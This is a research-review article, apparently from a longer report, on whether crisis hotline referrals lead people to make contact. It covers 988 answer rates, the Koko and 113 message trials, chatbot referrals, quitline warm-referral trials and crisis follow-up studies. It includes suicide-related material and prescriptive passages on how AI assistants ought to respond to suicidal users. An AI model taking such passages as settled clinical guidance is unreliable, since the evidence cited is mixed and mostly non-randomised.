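People who did contact the national line in writing used to often get no reply. In 2020 it answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to figures that Swaminathan and colleagues cite. Across calls, texts and chats, 30% of contacts were cut off in May 2022, shortly before 988 began. KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary* reports that this had fallen to 9% by 2025.

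GAO's audit gives separate figures for each kind of contact. The first two columns cover July 2022 to September 2025. The last shows how much local centres handled themselves in September 2025, without passing contacts to the national backup centres.

| Contact | Share answered each month | Average wait each month | Share answered locally in the median state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds | 88% |
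| Texts | Between 82% and 100% | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes | 60% |
| Chats | Between 70% and 99% | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes | 55% |

GAO counts a contact as unanswered if it ended before a counsellor replied, even if the person changed their mind or the connection dropped, so an unanswered contact doesn't always mean that the service failed. But counting starts only once someone has chosen a service from the menu. If Dana texted 988, saw the menu and put her phone down, she would not appear in the answer rate.

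Texts and chats are more likely than calls to go unanswered when demand jumps. A surge in June and July 2024 lowered their answer rates and lengthened waits. Rates fell again between June and September 2025, when text volume rose and conversations grew longer. Demand has kept growing since, and KFF found that total contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier.

The chance that a call is answered may be different in other countries. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* reports that Lifeline, Australia's national crisis service, answered 84.5% of calls in the year to mid-2020, but that one call in five went unanswered in 2021.

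Services can also close. 988 had a separate option for LGBTQ+ young people, which received nearly 70,000 contacts in June 2025 and shut down the following month. Congress later restored the funding, but in March 2026 officials were still working out how to use it. An AI assistant that relied on older information could have sent a teenager to an option that had closed.

Getting through is still a much smaller obstacle than deciding to call. By late 2025, about 10% of 988's callers were not reaching anyone. In the American advertising campaign, more than 99% of ad showings did not lead to a call. Many of the searchers who saw the ads didn't need a hotline, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

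### What happens after a chatbot gives the number

No maker of a general-purpose AI assistant appears to have published how many users click or call a crisis line after the assistant suggests one, though companies could probably count some of the clicks. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT shows helplines for the user's country, which people can contact with one click. ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines, helped set this up. The user's message goes to the crisis service and OpenAI does not see the conversation, so OpenAI could know that a user clicked but not whether anyone replied.

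The button is meant to make contacting a helpline easier. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, had told the newsletter Platformer that pressing a button might be easier than switching to a phone app. That seems likely. The button addresses the "too much time or effort" that ResourceBot's users gave as a reason in 20% of follow-up surveys, but it does less for the larger number who thought a hotline would not help.

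Some people do follow a chatbot's suggestion to contact a helpline. Many callers have told European online safety helplines that AI tools, particularly ChatGPT, directed them there, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest helpline trends quarter 4 2025*. In South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026), a counsellor at India's national mental health line described a caller who had talked to ChatGPT for hours before ringing. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* (2026) reports similar calls to British support lines for survivors of organised abuse.

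These accounts show that chatbot referrals sometimes work, but not how often, because a helpline hears only from people who call. To work out a rate, researchers would also need to know how many people got the same suggestion and didn't call.

Helplines may soon have better figures on how many of the people who contact them have talked to an AI. Child Helpline International's *Guidelines on Children's Use of AI for Seeking Help and Emotional Support* (2026) advise counsellors to ask, where appropriate, whether a child has talked to an AI about the problem, and to record which platform it was. If AI companies published how often they showed each helpline, researchers could compare the two totals without anyone sharing a conversation.

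Even a low rate would matter to helplines. Based on OpenAI's estimate, NPR reports that more than 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week now show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 2.4% of them called a helpline, the rate among Wysa's users, that would be about 32,000 people a week worldwide. Wysa's rate may not apply to ChatGPT, but a change to the button that led more people to call could also lengthen a helpline's queue.

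### What an assistant can add to a number

The search notices had to work at a glance, but an assistant can ask Dana whether she would be willing to text 988, tell her what will happen if she does, and keep her company through a twelve-minute wait. Afterwards it can ask whether anyone answered and, if nobody did, suggest another service or help her think of someone she knows. An assistant can do all this without a human. However, ResourceBot also asked people what was putting them off, and hardly any of them went on to contact a service. Randomised trials could test whether a better-worded message would do more. The song had a story and weeks of public attention behind it, while an assistant can offer at most a short description of how a call might go.

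Because most people probably won't use the number, an assistant should give it early and then keep helping. If Dana ignores it, the assistant can still ask about her sister and about getting through the next ten minutes. It can mention 988 again later, when she may be more willing to try it.

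## Can better wording get more people to use the number?

Better wording probably gets a few more people to use the number, though the three trials that have tested it disagree. On Koko, the automated peer-support platform, people who got more than a list of crisis services were more likely to say afterwards that they had used some kind of help. On the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention service, messages that answered people's particular worries did not make them more likely to click through to the helpline. All three trials tested automated text alone, so they are closer to an AI assistant's situation than any study of human counsellors.

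### Koko asks what is stopping people

Suppose Dana had posted on Koko that she had failed her exams and did not want to be here any more. If the classifier had flagged her post, KokoBot, the platform's scripted chatbot, would have asked her a few questions and shown her crisis services for her country.

In the trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues, 1,580 flagged users reached this point. Of these, 805 were chosen at random to go back to using Koko with nothing further. KokoBot asked the other 775 to say honestly how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% said "very likely", and KokoBot left them to do so. The rest saw a menu of reasons for not using a crisis service. Tapping a reason brought up a barrier reduction message of two or three sentences, which acknowledged the worry and tried to correct any misunderstanding behind it.

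Users could choose more than one reason:

| Reason for not using the services | Share of those who were not "very likely" to use them |
|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53.1% |
| Don't want the police called | 42.5% |
| Thoughts are too intense | 30.7% |
| Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Don't have a phone | 13.7% |

If Dana had tapped the reason about the police, she would have read that rescues happen in fewer than 1% of cases. That figure fits Crisis Text Line's record but is too low for phone calls to the US Lifeline.

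Before the trial, Koko asked users why they avoided the services. In 13% of a random sample of 245 answers, the person said they were not really in danger and could cope alone. Koko left this reason off the menu because the researchers could not tell whether someone who gave it was mistaken. They worried that contradicting the person would seem dismissive and make them less likely to seek help.

#### What the users said later

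Five hours after showing the list, Koko sent a notification asking whether the user had tried any of the resources. Only 652 people (41%) answered, typically about eleven hours after seeing the list. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions and messages said they had tried a resource, compared with 39.8% of the group that got only the list. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (P = .02).

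Both percentages are probably too high, because someone who ignores a follow-up question may well have ignored the services too. Users Koko had classed as high-risk were also slightly less likely to answer. An intention-to-treat analysis deals with this by counting everyone who was randomised, including those who dropped out. If everyone who did not answer had used none of the services, the figures would be 159 of 775 (20.5%) and 130 of 805 (16.1%).

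Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of 1.27, although the paper prints 1.20. Koko would have to give the extra questions and messages to about 23 flagged users for one more of them to report using a service. The true rates are probably between the two sets of figures, since some people who never answered must have contacted someone.

Few of these people had phoned a hotline. In the group that got the messages, 18.5% of those who answered had used a text line and 5.2% a phone hotline, compared with 14.4% and 4.6% in the other group. Counting everyone Koko had flagged, about 2% in each group reported phoning a hotline, similar to the low rates among people who see a hotline number elsewhere. More than four in ten of those who had used something did not say what it was, so the real share who phoned could be higher. Still, there is no sign that the messages led to more phone calls. People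 who are already typing to an app may find it easier to text than to call.

#### The question or the answer?

The trial can't show which part of the intervention caused the effect. Only the group that got the messages had to say how likely they were to use the services, and stating an intention can change what people do. Jaroszewski and colleagues found that neither the kind of reason a user explored nor the number of reasons was associated with using a service. If the messages worked by correcting particular misunderstandings, we might expect some to work better than others. But the groups for each reason were small, so the trial could easily have missed such a difference.

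The extra questions may also have changed what people reported. If KokoBot had asked Dana what was stopping her and tried to reassure her, she might have felt awkward telling it that evening that she had done nothing. Someone who had only seen a list would have less reason to feel awkward.

### A bigger offer

The later Koko trial changed what people were offered as well as how the platform described it. The standard practice on social media is to show crisis hotlines automatically to anyone who searches for or posts about topics such as suicide. In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) randomised 374 users to get either this standard response or an enhanced one that took about a minute to read. The enhanced response acknowledged what the person was going through, included a testimonial, and offered a safety plan and mini-courses.

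Ten minutes later, 78.0% of the enhanced group said they had used a resource, compared with 38.6% of the others.

Counting people who did not answer as having used nothing means multiplying each percentage by the share of the group that answered. If 40% of each group had answered, roughly as in the earlier trial, the results would be 31% and 15%, and the enhanced group would still be twice as likely to have used something. Its lead would disappear only if it had answered at about half the rate of the other group, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

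A bigger problem is that the resources counted included more than crisis lines. The enhanced group had more things to use, some of them on the screen. Dana could have started a safety plan within ten minutes without contacting anybody, but she might not have reached a counsellor in that time, given 988's waits. The result is therefore weak evidence about hotline use. Fewer people in the enhanced group may even have contacted a crisis line, because they had found something else to do.

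That would matter less if the alternatives helped. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, by Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), describes three of Koko's mini-courses, each lasting five to eight minutes. In one, Dana would choose something she values, such as her friendships, plan a small activity related to it, and think about what might get in the way. Another is for teenagers who harm themselves, and the third teaches people to look at a stressful situation differently.

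Between a quarter and just over half of the people who started a course finished it. In the two courses that measured hopelessness, those who finished felt considerably less hopeless than when they began. This comparison has no control group, so they might have improved anyway, and it is weaker still because it leaves out everyone who gave up partway. One of the courses is a shortened version of a 20-to-30-minute course that has better evidence behind it. In a trial with 2,452 adolescents, the longer course reduced symptoms of depression three months later, compared with a supportive programme of a different kind.

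Other research on single-session help is also encouraging. Northwestern University's *Single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025) reports on 24 systematic reviews covering 415 trials. Of those reviews, 83% found a benefit for at least one outcome. The outcomes included anxiety, eating problems and starting treatment. The finding is not specifically about people in suicidal crisis.

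### People who had already found the helpline

Every month about 3,800 people take an anonymous test on 113's website that measures how severe their suicidal thoughts are. About 70% score above the cutoff for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% of test-takers go on to the page about contacting 113's helpline.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried to change this with messages modelled on Koko's. Their study included 1,222 test-takers aged 16 or over, recruited in late 2022, who had severe suicidal thoughts and did not say they were very likely to contact 113. Each had to choose a reason why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. Then 610 of them read a message written for the reason they had chosen, while the 612 in the comparison group read the site's general advice.

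If Dana had chosen "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", her page would have shown some friendly advice, a quotation from someone who had sought help, two quotations from counsellors, and a graphic showing that 113 gets about 450 requests for help a day. The designers had also wanted to include the counsellors' names and photographs, but dropped the idea when staff raised privacy concerns, according to the trial's protocol (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023).

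At the end, each person chose between two buttons, one to leave and one to go to the helpline. Of those who finished, 33.1% in the tailored group chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% in the general-advice group. If everyone who dropped out counts as not choosing the helpline, the figures are 20.0% and 23.5%. Either difference could easily be due to chance, so the tailored messages did not measurably help or hurt. The results were similar for men and for people aged 40 and over, two groups the team particularly hoped to reach.

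The messages did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline later. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 2.41 to 2.78 in the tailored group and from 2.40 to 2.55 in the other group. The gain is small, and because 113 is anonymous, nobody knows whether any of these people got in touch afterwards.

People often fail to act on such intentions. A review cited by Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* found that programmes to encourage help-seeking improved people's attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour. Still, someone who moves from "unlikely" to "maybe" may be a little closer to calling on another night. Ajmani and colleagues, who also interviewed 16 mental health experts, argue that an assistant should aim to make the person readier to take a positive step. By that standard, the messages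 achieved something, but the trial can't show whether the effect lasted until the next morning.

#### A third clicked in both groups

The trial's most interesting result may be the high click rate in both groups. Fewer than one in ten ordinary test-takers visit the contact page, so even if every visitor were among the 70% with severe thoughts, the rate in that group would be at most about 14%. In the trial, about a third of those who finished clicked, which is more than a fifth of everyone randomised, even though the researchers had excluded the people keenest to call.

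Unlike ordinary test-takers, both groups saw a question about what was putting them off, and then a simple choice with a direct link to the helpline. Either the question or the link could have raised the number of clicks by itself, and the tailored messages may have added nothing for that reason. This would also fit the Koko trial, where only the group that got the messages had to answer any questions about using the services.

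However, nobody was randomly assigned to see the question and the button or not. The trial's participants had agreed to take part in a study to improve the test, so they may have been more patient or more open to help than other visitors. They also had to choose one button or the other to finish, whereas an ordinary visitor can just close the page. Some may have clicked out of curiosity. A new trial could settle this quite cheaply by randomly assigning test-takers to see the question, the button, both or neither.

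### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | What the comparison group got | What the researchers counted | Result among those who answered or finished | Result counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | A list of crisis services | Saying, hours later, that they had tried any of them | 48.9% against 39.8% | 20.5% against 16.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Crisis hotlines | Saying, ten minutes later, that they had used a resource | 78.0% against 38.6% | Depends on how many answered |
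| Van der Burgt and colleagues | A question about their reason, general advice and a link | Clicking the link to the helpline straight away | 33.1% against 35.7% | 20.0% against 23.5% |

The trials probably disagree largely because they used different comparison groups. Koko's first trial tested questions and messages together against a bare list. The Dutch trial gave everyone the question and the link, and tested only whether a tailored message worked better than a general one. Both results could be right if asking people about their reasons helps and the exact wording of the reply matters little.

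The studies also measured different outcomes. The 113 study recorded clicks, which don't depend on memory or politeness but miss anyone who rang the next day. Koko's follow-up could pick up later contact, but it relied on what people reported, and "tried" could mean anything from a long conversation to a glance at a website.

Koko's users also differed from the people in the Dutch trial. In a separate survey, their average age was about 18, and they had come to swap messages with their peers. Many may never have thought about a crisis line, so a fact about the police could be new to them. The people in the Dutch trial had gone to a suicide prevention website, taken its test and still did not want to call. At least some of them knew what the helpline was and had decided against it, and a paragraph of text is less likely to change that decision.

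Robert Morris co-founded Koko and co-authored both trials on the platform, so he had an interest in showing that it works. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the first paper gives enough detail for readers to redo its main calculation, but no independent team has repeated either trial. Several of the Dutch researchers work for 113 and wanted its messages to succeed. They published a result that went against their hopes, which is some reason to trust it.

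Despite their different results, the first Koko trial and the Dutch trial are both compatible with a small benefit from barrier reduction messages. In the Koko trial, the plausible gain among people who answered ranged from about one percentage point to 18. The Dutch team designed their trial to detect a gain of ten points, based on Koko's result. Their data make a gain of more than about four points unlikely, but the trial could have missed a gain of one or two.

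### What people have against calling

A short message can correct a false belief, but people give many other reasons for not calling. In the Dutch trial, 27% of participants who finished thought their problems were not serious enough, and 21% did not think 113 could help. 19% were scared to talk about their feelings, 12% preferred to solve the problem themselves, and 11% were afraid that people would find out.

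The reason participants chose most often was close to the one Koko had left off its menu. 113 could respond to it more easily because its helpline takes calls from people who are unsure whether they should call, and all the participants had already scored above the cutoff for severe suicidal thoughts. But telling them they were welcome did not increase clicks.

The answers people give also depend on how researchers ask. When the helpline 113 invited test-takers to explain in their own words, 1,083 people with severe suicidal thoughts gave usable answers. The most common reason, given 259 times, was that people believed a conversation would not work. Some had had professional help before and felt that nothing had changed. ResourceBot's users often gave this reason too, and a general claim that helplines work does little to address it.

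Fear of the conversation came up 151 times, and difficulty talking about suicidal feelings 148 times. Van der Burgt and colleagues quote people who did not know what to expect or what they would say. These are practical problems that someone could help with. If Dana cannot think how to begin, an assistant could help her write a first text to 988: "I failed my exams and I've been thinking about suicide most nights. I don't know what to say next." She would only have to copy and send it. Neither Koko nor 113 tested anything like this.

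People who confide in AI often give reasons that concern other people more than hotlines. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Asked why they had turned to it instead of a person, 62% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, and 53% feared being judged or misunderstood. About a fifth were afraid of what would happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that going into hospital would leave no one to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

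Telling this person that hospital stays are rare would not remove the worry. A better reply would ask who else could look after the husband for a night or two, or what the participant could tell a counsellor at the start of a call. This takes a conversation, because a menu covers only the reasons its designers thought of.

### Would a chatbot do it better?

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether a language model can raise hotline use by having this conversation. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research that follows up with people to see how chatbots' responses affect them. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which kinds of reply best support help-seeking after a person refuses a referral.

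The closest experiment is *An Interactive Suicide Ideation Self-Test Service for Helping People Resolve Barriers* (Chen, 2021), a master's thesis written with 113. Chen built a chatbot that took people through the self-test and tried to relieve their worries about calling. She compared it with an ordinary questionnaire followed by written replies to the same kinds of worry. The questionnaire increased people's motivation to contact a helpline more than the chatbot did, and people found it more useful and more satisfying.

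The 147 participants were healthy volunteers, so their answers may not show how people with suicidal thoughts would react. The chatbot also came before ChatGPT and could not respond to an unexpected worry as a current assistant can. Still, Chen's result suggests we shouldn't assume that people will find a conversation more persuasive than a page of text. People can skim a page quickly, but a chatbot makes them wait for each message and may seem to be steering them.

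Today's assistants could easily ask what is stopping someone from getting help, but they rarely do. In simulated conversations with 17 chatbots, Nepal and colleagues had a user mention suicidal thoughts and then turn down every suggestion of outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that kept urging the user to get help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user.

Repeatedly suggesting professional or crisis support may not achieve much. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants said an AI had suggested it, but those who received the suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. People were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted if the AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer (odds ratio 2.00). That suggestion was also more closely associated with contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was.

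This doesn't show that one suggestion works and the other doesn't. An assistant is more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one, and that person may have found it easier to reach out anyway. Because nearly everyone had been told to see a professional, the survey had few people to compare them with. But the pattern is a good reason to run a trial in which an assistant suggests a friend to some people and only a hotline to others.

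### Asking first and offering more than a number

An AI assistant can do nearly everything that the messages in these trials relied on. It can ask Dana what would stop her from texting 988, answer that worry, and put a link beside the answer. This may get only a few more people in every hundred to use the number, but asking takes little effort and could matter a great deal to those few. Asking may also be the part that helped most, so an assistant should ask before it reassures her. Its answers have to be true, though. If Dana is afraid of the police, it should tell her that a visit is unlikely but possible. If it promises that a visit will never happen, she could lose trust in both the helpline and the assistant.

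The assistant should also offer more than one kind of help. According to *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 53% of those who sought help went to a health care provider, 40% to family or friends, and 17.5% to 988. If Dana says no to a phone call, she might say yes to a text line, to messaging her sister, or to writing a safety plan. In Koko's trials, people were more willing to text than to phone, and even more willing when some of the help was already on the screen. An assistant can offer all of these in the same conversation, but it should keep mentioning people Dana can contact even after she finishes a safety plan, because she may still need one of them before morning.

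## Does making the connection work better than giving a number?

Making the connection probably works much better than giving a number at getting someone into a first conversation. In two randomised trials with smokers, some clinics passed patients' phone numbers to a helpline and others handed out the helpline's card. The clinics that passed on numbers got 13 times as many smokers into treatment in one trial and almost 30 times as many in the other. No finished trial appears to have made the same comparison with suicidal people. Studies of crisis callers are broadly encouraging, but most have no comparison group.

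### From a link to a phone call

Suppose Sam's conversation with Dana is ending and he wants her to reach somebody else. He could do this in several ways, listed here from the least work for him and his service to the most:

| Form of referral | What Sam or his service does | What Dana still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One-tap link | Sends a button that opens a chat with the other service | Tap it, write a first message and wait |
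| Transfer | Stays until the other service answers, then introduces her | Carry on talking |
| Booked appointment | Arranges a time with the student counselling office | Turn up |
| Contact by the other service | Passes on her name and number, with her permission | Answer the phone |
| Later check-in | Gets in touch days later to ask how she is and whether the referral worked | Reply |

A one-tap link is a borderline case. It saves Dana some effort, but she still has to make contact herself, so it is effectively a convenient cold referral. The other forms require more from both Sam and Dana. Another texter may have to wait while Sam stays with Dana during a transfer, and Dana has to give up some of her anonymity if she wants a call back.

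### Smokers and the quitline

A quitline is a free telephone service that coaches people through quitting smoking. Doctors often recommend one by giving patients the number, but most of those patients never call. *Ask-Advise-Connect* (Vidrine, Shete and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative at ten family practices in Houston. *Efficacy of Ask Advise Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System* reports the same team's repeat of the trial at ten clinics serving mostly low-income patients.

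Staff at every clinic asked patients whether they smoked and briefly advised smokers to quit. At half of the clinics, chosen at random, they then offered smokers a card with the quitline's number. At the other half, they asked smokers whether the quitline could contact them. If a smoker agreed, staff electronically sent the quitline their name and phone number, and the quitline called within 48 hours.

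| Share of all the smokers identified | Clinics that offered a card | Clinics that passed on details |
|---|---|---|
| Family practices: enrolled in treatment | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| Low-income clinics: spoke to the quitline | 0.5% | 23.6% |
| Low-income clinics: enrolled in treatment | 0.5% | 14.7% |

The few people who called the quitline on their own were more committed. At the low-income clinics, 53 of the 56 who did so (95%) enrolled, compared with 62% of those who spoke to the quitline after it called them. But the quitline's calls reached many people who were less sure, and over a thousand of them enrolled. Comparing only the people who got through would have made the card look more effective than the calls.

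Ten clinics is a small number to randomise, and nobody checked whether staff gave the same advice everywhere, but neither problem could easily explain such a large gap. It matters more that the second trial did not record whether anyone stopped smoking. *Promoting nurse‐led behaviour change interventions to prevent cardiovascular disease in disadvantaged communities* reports that when 13 clinics later adopted the same approach, many patients took up treatment, but biochemical tests confirmed quitting in far fewer patients than reported it. A warm referral can therefore get people to a service without ensuring that the service helps them.

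Sending the number by text instead of on a card does not seem to change much. *Texting to Recruit Unassisted Tobacco Users* (Valencia, Dove and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the Los Angeles County health department sent 4,171 smokers a single text with a quitline number. About 1.5% called and 0.5% got treatment, roughly the same as with the cards in Houston. The department randomly offered half of the smokers free coaching and the other half free nicotine patches, but the results did not clearly differ. Valencia and colleagues still consider the text worthwhile because it cost so little. They may be right, but the trial had no comparison group that went without a text, so some of the callers might have called anyway.

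### How far does a smoker resemble someone in crisis?

Smokers and suicidal people are often ambivalent about getting help, and both can easily put off ringing a stranger. The quitline trials show how many people say yes when asked but never make the call themselves. There is no obvious reason this would happen only with smokers.

But someone at imminent risk cannot wait two days for a call, as a smoker can. Dana may also have more reason to refuse. The Houston clinics already had their patients' phone numbers, and a smoker who agreed risked little more than an unwelcome call. Dana would have to give her number to a service she might fear could send the police.

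She also chose to text, so she might not answer a call from an unfamiliar number. Phone counselling has limited appeal among smokers, and quitlines reach only 1% to 2% of them nationally, according to the trial protocol *Evaluating the Efficacy of Automated Smoking Treatment for People With HIV*.

A smaller randomised trial, *‘Quitlink’*, is closer to Dana's situation because its participants were using mental health services in Victoria, Australia. Of the 54 people assigned to a warm referral, 48 agreed to let the quitline ring them, and 45 received calls. Those who received calls had an average of five, lasting almost three hours in total. In the control group, six of 55 people contacted the quitline.

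They had also volunteered for a trial about smoking, and the warm referral came with a dedicated counsellor and free nicotine replacement, so the difference cannot be due to the referral alone. Still, the trial suggests that being unwell does not stop most people from accepting a call they have agreed to.

These results are most relevant to what Dana does in the morning. If Sam could ask the student counselling office to ring her, she would be in much the same position as the Houston smokers. The results are a poor guide to keeping her safe until then.

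### What suicidal callers did with their referrals

Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 adults who had called the Lifeline in 2006 or 2007 and received a referral, including 376 who had been suicidal. The study was not randomised. About two weeks after the call, 44% of the suicidal callers said they had followed up a referral of some kind. Among those referred to mental health care, 52% had used some, though not always the service the counsellor had suggested.

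When the counsellor sent suicidal callers back to a therapist or clinic they already knew, 68% went, compared with only 14% when the counsellor suggested somewhere new. Callers who were already in treatment may simply have kept their next appointment, so the 44% doesn't show how much care the Lifeline's referrals led to. Of the suicidal callers who were not in treatment when they rang, 24% used a mental health service afterwards.

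The interviewers asked 85 suicidal callers why they had not used a service. The last column below is an inference from their answers, because the study did not test different kinds of referral.

| Reason | Share | Would making the connection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the problem would pass, or that they could handle it | 51% | Perhaps, if the service rang while they still wanted help |
| Cost or lack of insurance | 41% | Only if the counsellor found something free or covered |
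| Distrust, a bad experience or stigma | 32% | A little, if the counsellor could introduce a particular person |
| Personal reasons, such as losing the number or being too busy | 29% | Often |
| Waiting lists, transport or no suitable provider | 24% | Sometimes, if the counsellor could book a place |

The interviewers did not ask everyone this question. Of the 113 suicidal callers who had a mental health referral but used no service, 22 could not remember the referral, and six had contacted a service that had not yet called back. Forgetting is less of a problem for texters, because the name of the service stays on their phone. A written referral would not have helped the six waiting for a reply, but a counsellor who checked in a few days later might have followed up with the service.

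#### A line with its own hospitals

The Veterans Crisis Line can do more than most hotlines because it works with a national health system run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its counsellors can refer callers to a suicide prevention coordinator, who is expected to contact them.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises a study that matched 13,444 referred callers to their medical records. Within a week, 91% of those who had used VA care in the previous five years had seen someone in person, compared with 71% of those who had not. *Veterans Crisis Line Call Outcomes* similarly reports that 85% of 599 veterans who rang in 2019 had some contact with health care in the following month.

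The 71% is far above the 14% of suicidal Lifeline callers who went to a new provider, but the two groups are hard to compare because the veterans had a health system they could use, while many Lifeline callers had no insurance. The records also covered only 64% of eligible referrals, and may have left out people who were more reluctant to identify themselves. Neither study of veterans randomly gave some callers a number and others a coordinator, so nobody knows how many would have sought care on their own.

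In a smaller study, researchers interviewed 155 users whom the line had referred to a suicide prevention team at a VA hospital. According to Gould and colleagues' 2025 study of phone callers, 87% were satisfied and 73% said the line had helped keep them safe. These answers are about the crisis line as a whole, so they are little evidence of whether the referral worked. The study was not randomised either.

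A warm referral can also fail after the crisis line sends it. The VA's inspector general found that coordinators had overstated how many veterans they reached within three days. They also hadn't spaced out their calls as required, which would have improved their chances of reaching someone. A crisis line that counted only the referrals it sent would have missed these failures.

### Getting in touch again

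Crisis centres can also do the follow-up themselves. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues describe a federal programme that paid counsellors to stay in contact with callers for a few days to several months, partly to help them get into longer-term care.

Gould, Lake and colleagues, in *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, studied 550 callers whom 41 counsellors at six centres had followed up. About 80% of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 91% said it had kept them safe. Callers at higher risk, and those who had attempted suicide before, were more likely to say so.

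This is encouraging because these are the people a service would most want to help. But the study was not randomised and, like the 2025 phone study, it relied on callers' guesses. People who found the calls intrusive may also have declined them or refused the interview.

Hoffberg and colleagues point out that follow-up requires a name or at least a phone number, which conflicts with crisis lines' tradition of anonymity. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (2022) included a sample consent form in its guidance for centres. A texter can still decline to be contacted, and the service then cannot learn whether the referral worked.

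Caring contacts are a lighter kind of check-in, in which a person receives several short letters or messages of concern over a period of months. The Incidental Economist's *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* describes such letters as effective in reducing suicides among high-risk people who have left hospital, but not every trial of caring contacts has found a benefit. People leaving hospital may also respond differently from someone who has spent forty minutes texting a stranger, so a crisis service should not assume the same letters would work for its texters.

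### Contacting people who have not asked

Some programmes contact people before they seek help. Levy, Teo and Nielsen describe one of these, Safe Social Spaces, in *An Intervention Program for Youths*. Staff at the Oregon nonprofit Lines for Life read recent posts on Discord and two peer-support platforms, look for young people who seem to be in crisis, and send them a private message. They continue the conversation with anyone who replies until that person has a safety plan, and they send a list of services to those who do not reply or who stop replying.

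By early 2024, staff had contacted more than 3,000 young people, and 61% had replied. Staff judged that they had helped to avoid self-harm or a suicide attempt in 163 cases, but this is uncertain because nobody could follow up the young people afterwards and there was no comparison group. The reply rate is more solid evidence. Most of these young people were willing to talk to someone who responded to what they had written, even though they had not contacted a crisis service.

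Part of that willingness may have come from not knowing who was writing, because staff did not say they worked for the programme unless the young person asked. Some young people might have ignored a message that openly came from a crisis organisation, while others might have felt deceived when they found out who had written to them. The work is also slow, with staff aiming for at least six new contacts per shift.

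#### When the person is already a client

Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings*, studied outreach by Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care mostly through employers. When someone's answers to a questionnaire suggested suicidal thoughts, the company's clinicians tried to contact the person several times within 24 hours. They reached 49% of 6,131 people.

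People the clinicians reached had their first appointment about a week sooner than those they did not reach. The researchers estimated that 17% of the people reached had suicidal thoughts again within six months, compared with 23% of the others.

The team did not randomise participants, and people who answer the phone may already be readier for treatment. The researchers also worked for Spring Health. But their most useful result may be that 93% of all participants attended an appointment within six months. Even if everyone the clinicians reached had attended, at least 85% of the others must have done so too. Spring Health offered a first appointment within two days, and employers or health plans paid for a set number of therapy sessions. For these people, having affordable care available may have mattered more than the call.

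#### Two randomised trials without results

Syfrah (2023), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes a randomised trial on RallyPoint, a social network for members of the US armed forces and veterans. RallyPoint's staff already sent a supportive message and a list of services to people whose posts caused concern. For half of those people, the trial added an automated pop-up with barrier reduction messages like Koko's. The trial ended early with only 29 people enrolled, and the listing gives no results. Even if it had finished, it would have tested wording more than warm referral, because both groups still had to contact services themselves.

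A French trial comes much closer. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. People aged 18 to 25 who have recently had suicidal thoughts write to an account on Facebook Messenger, where an automated program greets them and sends them to a website to join the study. The website randomly assigns them to receive either a list of services suited to their level of risk or a Messenger conversation with a nurse or psychologist. Once there is enough trust, the clinician moves the conversation to the phone and helps the person get into care.

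The researchers will compare the intensity of suicidal thoughts after three months, as well as suicide attempts and use of care. They had recruited 375 of the planned 386 people by December 2025 and expect to publish in early 2027.

The comparison is very relevant to AI assistants, because a list of services is roughly what an assistant gives someone now. But if the clinicians do better, the trial won't show whether the referral or their counselling made the difference. It also won't show whether contacting people whose posts look worrying helps, since everyone in the trial wrote in first.

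### Asking, removing steps and being expected

The quitline trials changed several things at once. Staff asked permission while the smoker was in front of them and thinking about quitting. After that, the smoker had almost nothing to do, and the person who called already knew who the smoker was and why they might want help. No study described here tested these features separately, so it is unclear which an assistant most needs to copy.

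An assistant is well placed to ask at the right moment. If Dana writes at one in the morning that she might talk to someone, it can ask straight away whether she wants help doing so, rather than waiting until nine, when she may feel differently. *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)* shows how the connection could then be made. Every two weeks, smokers receive an automated text offering a referral. If someone says yes, a member of the research team fills in the quitline's web form, and the quitline rings them.

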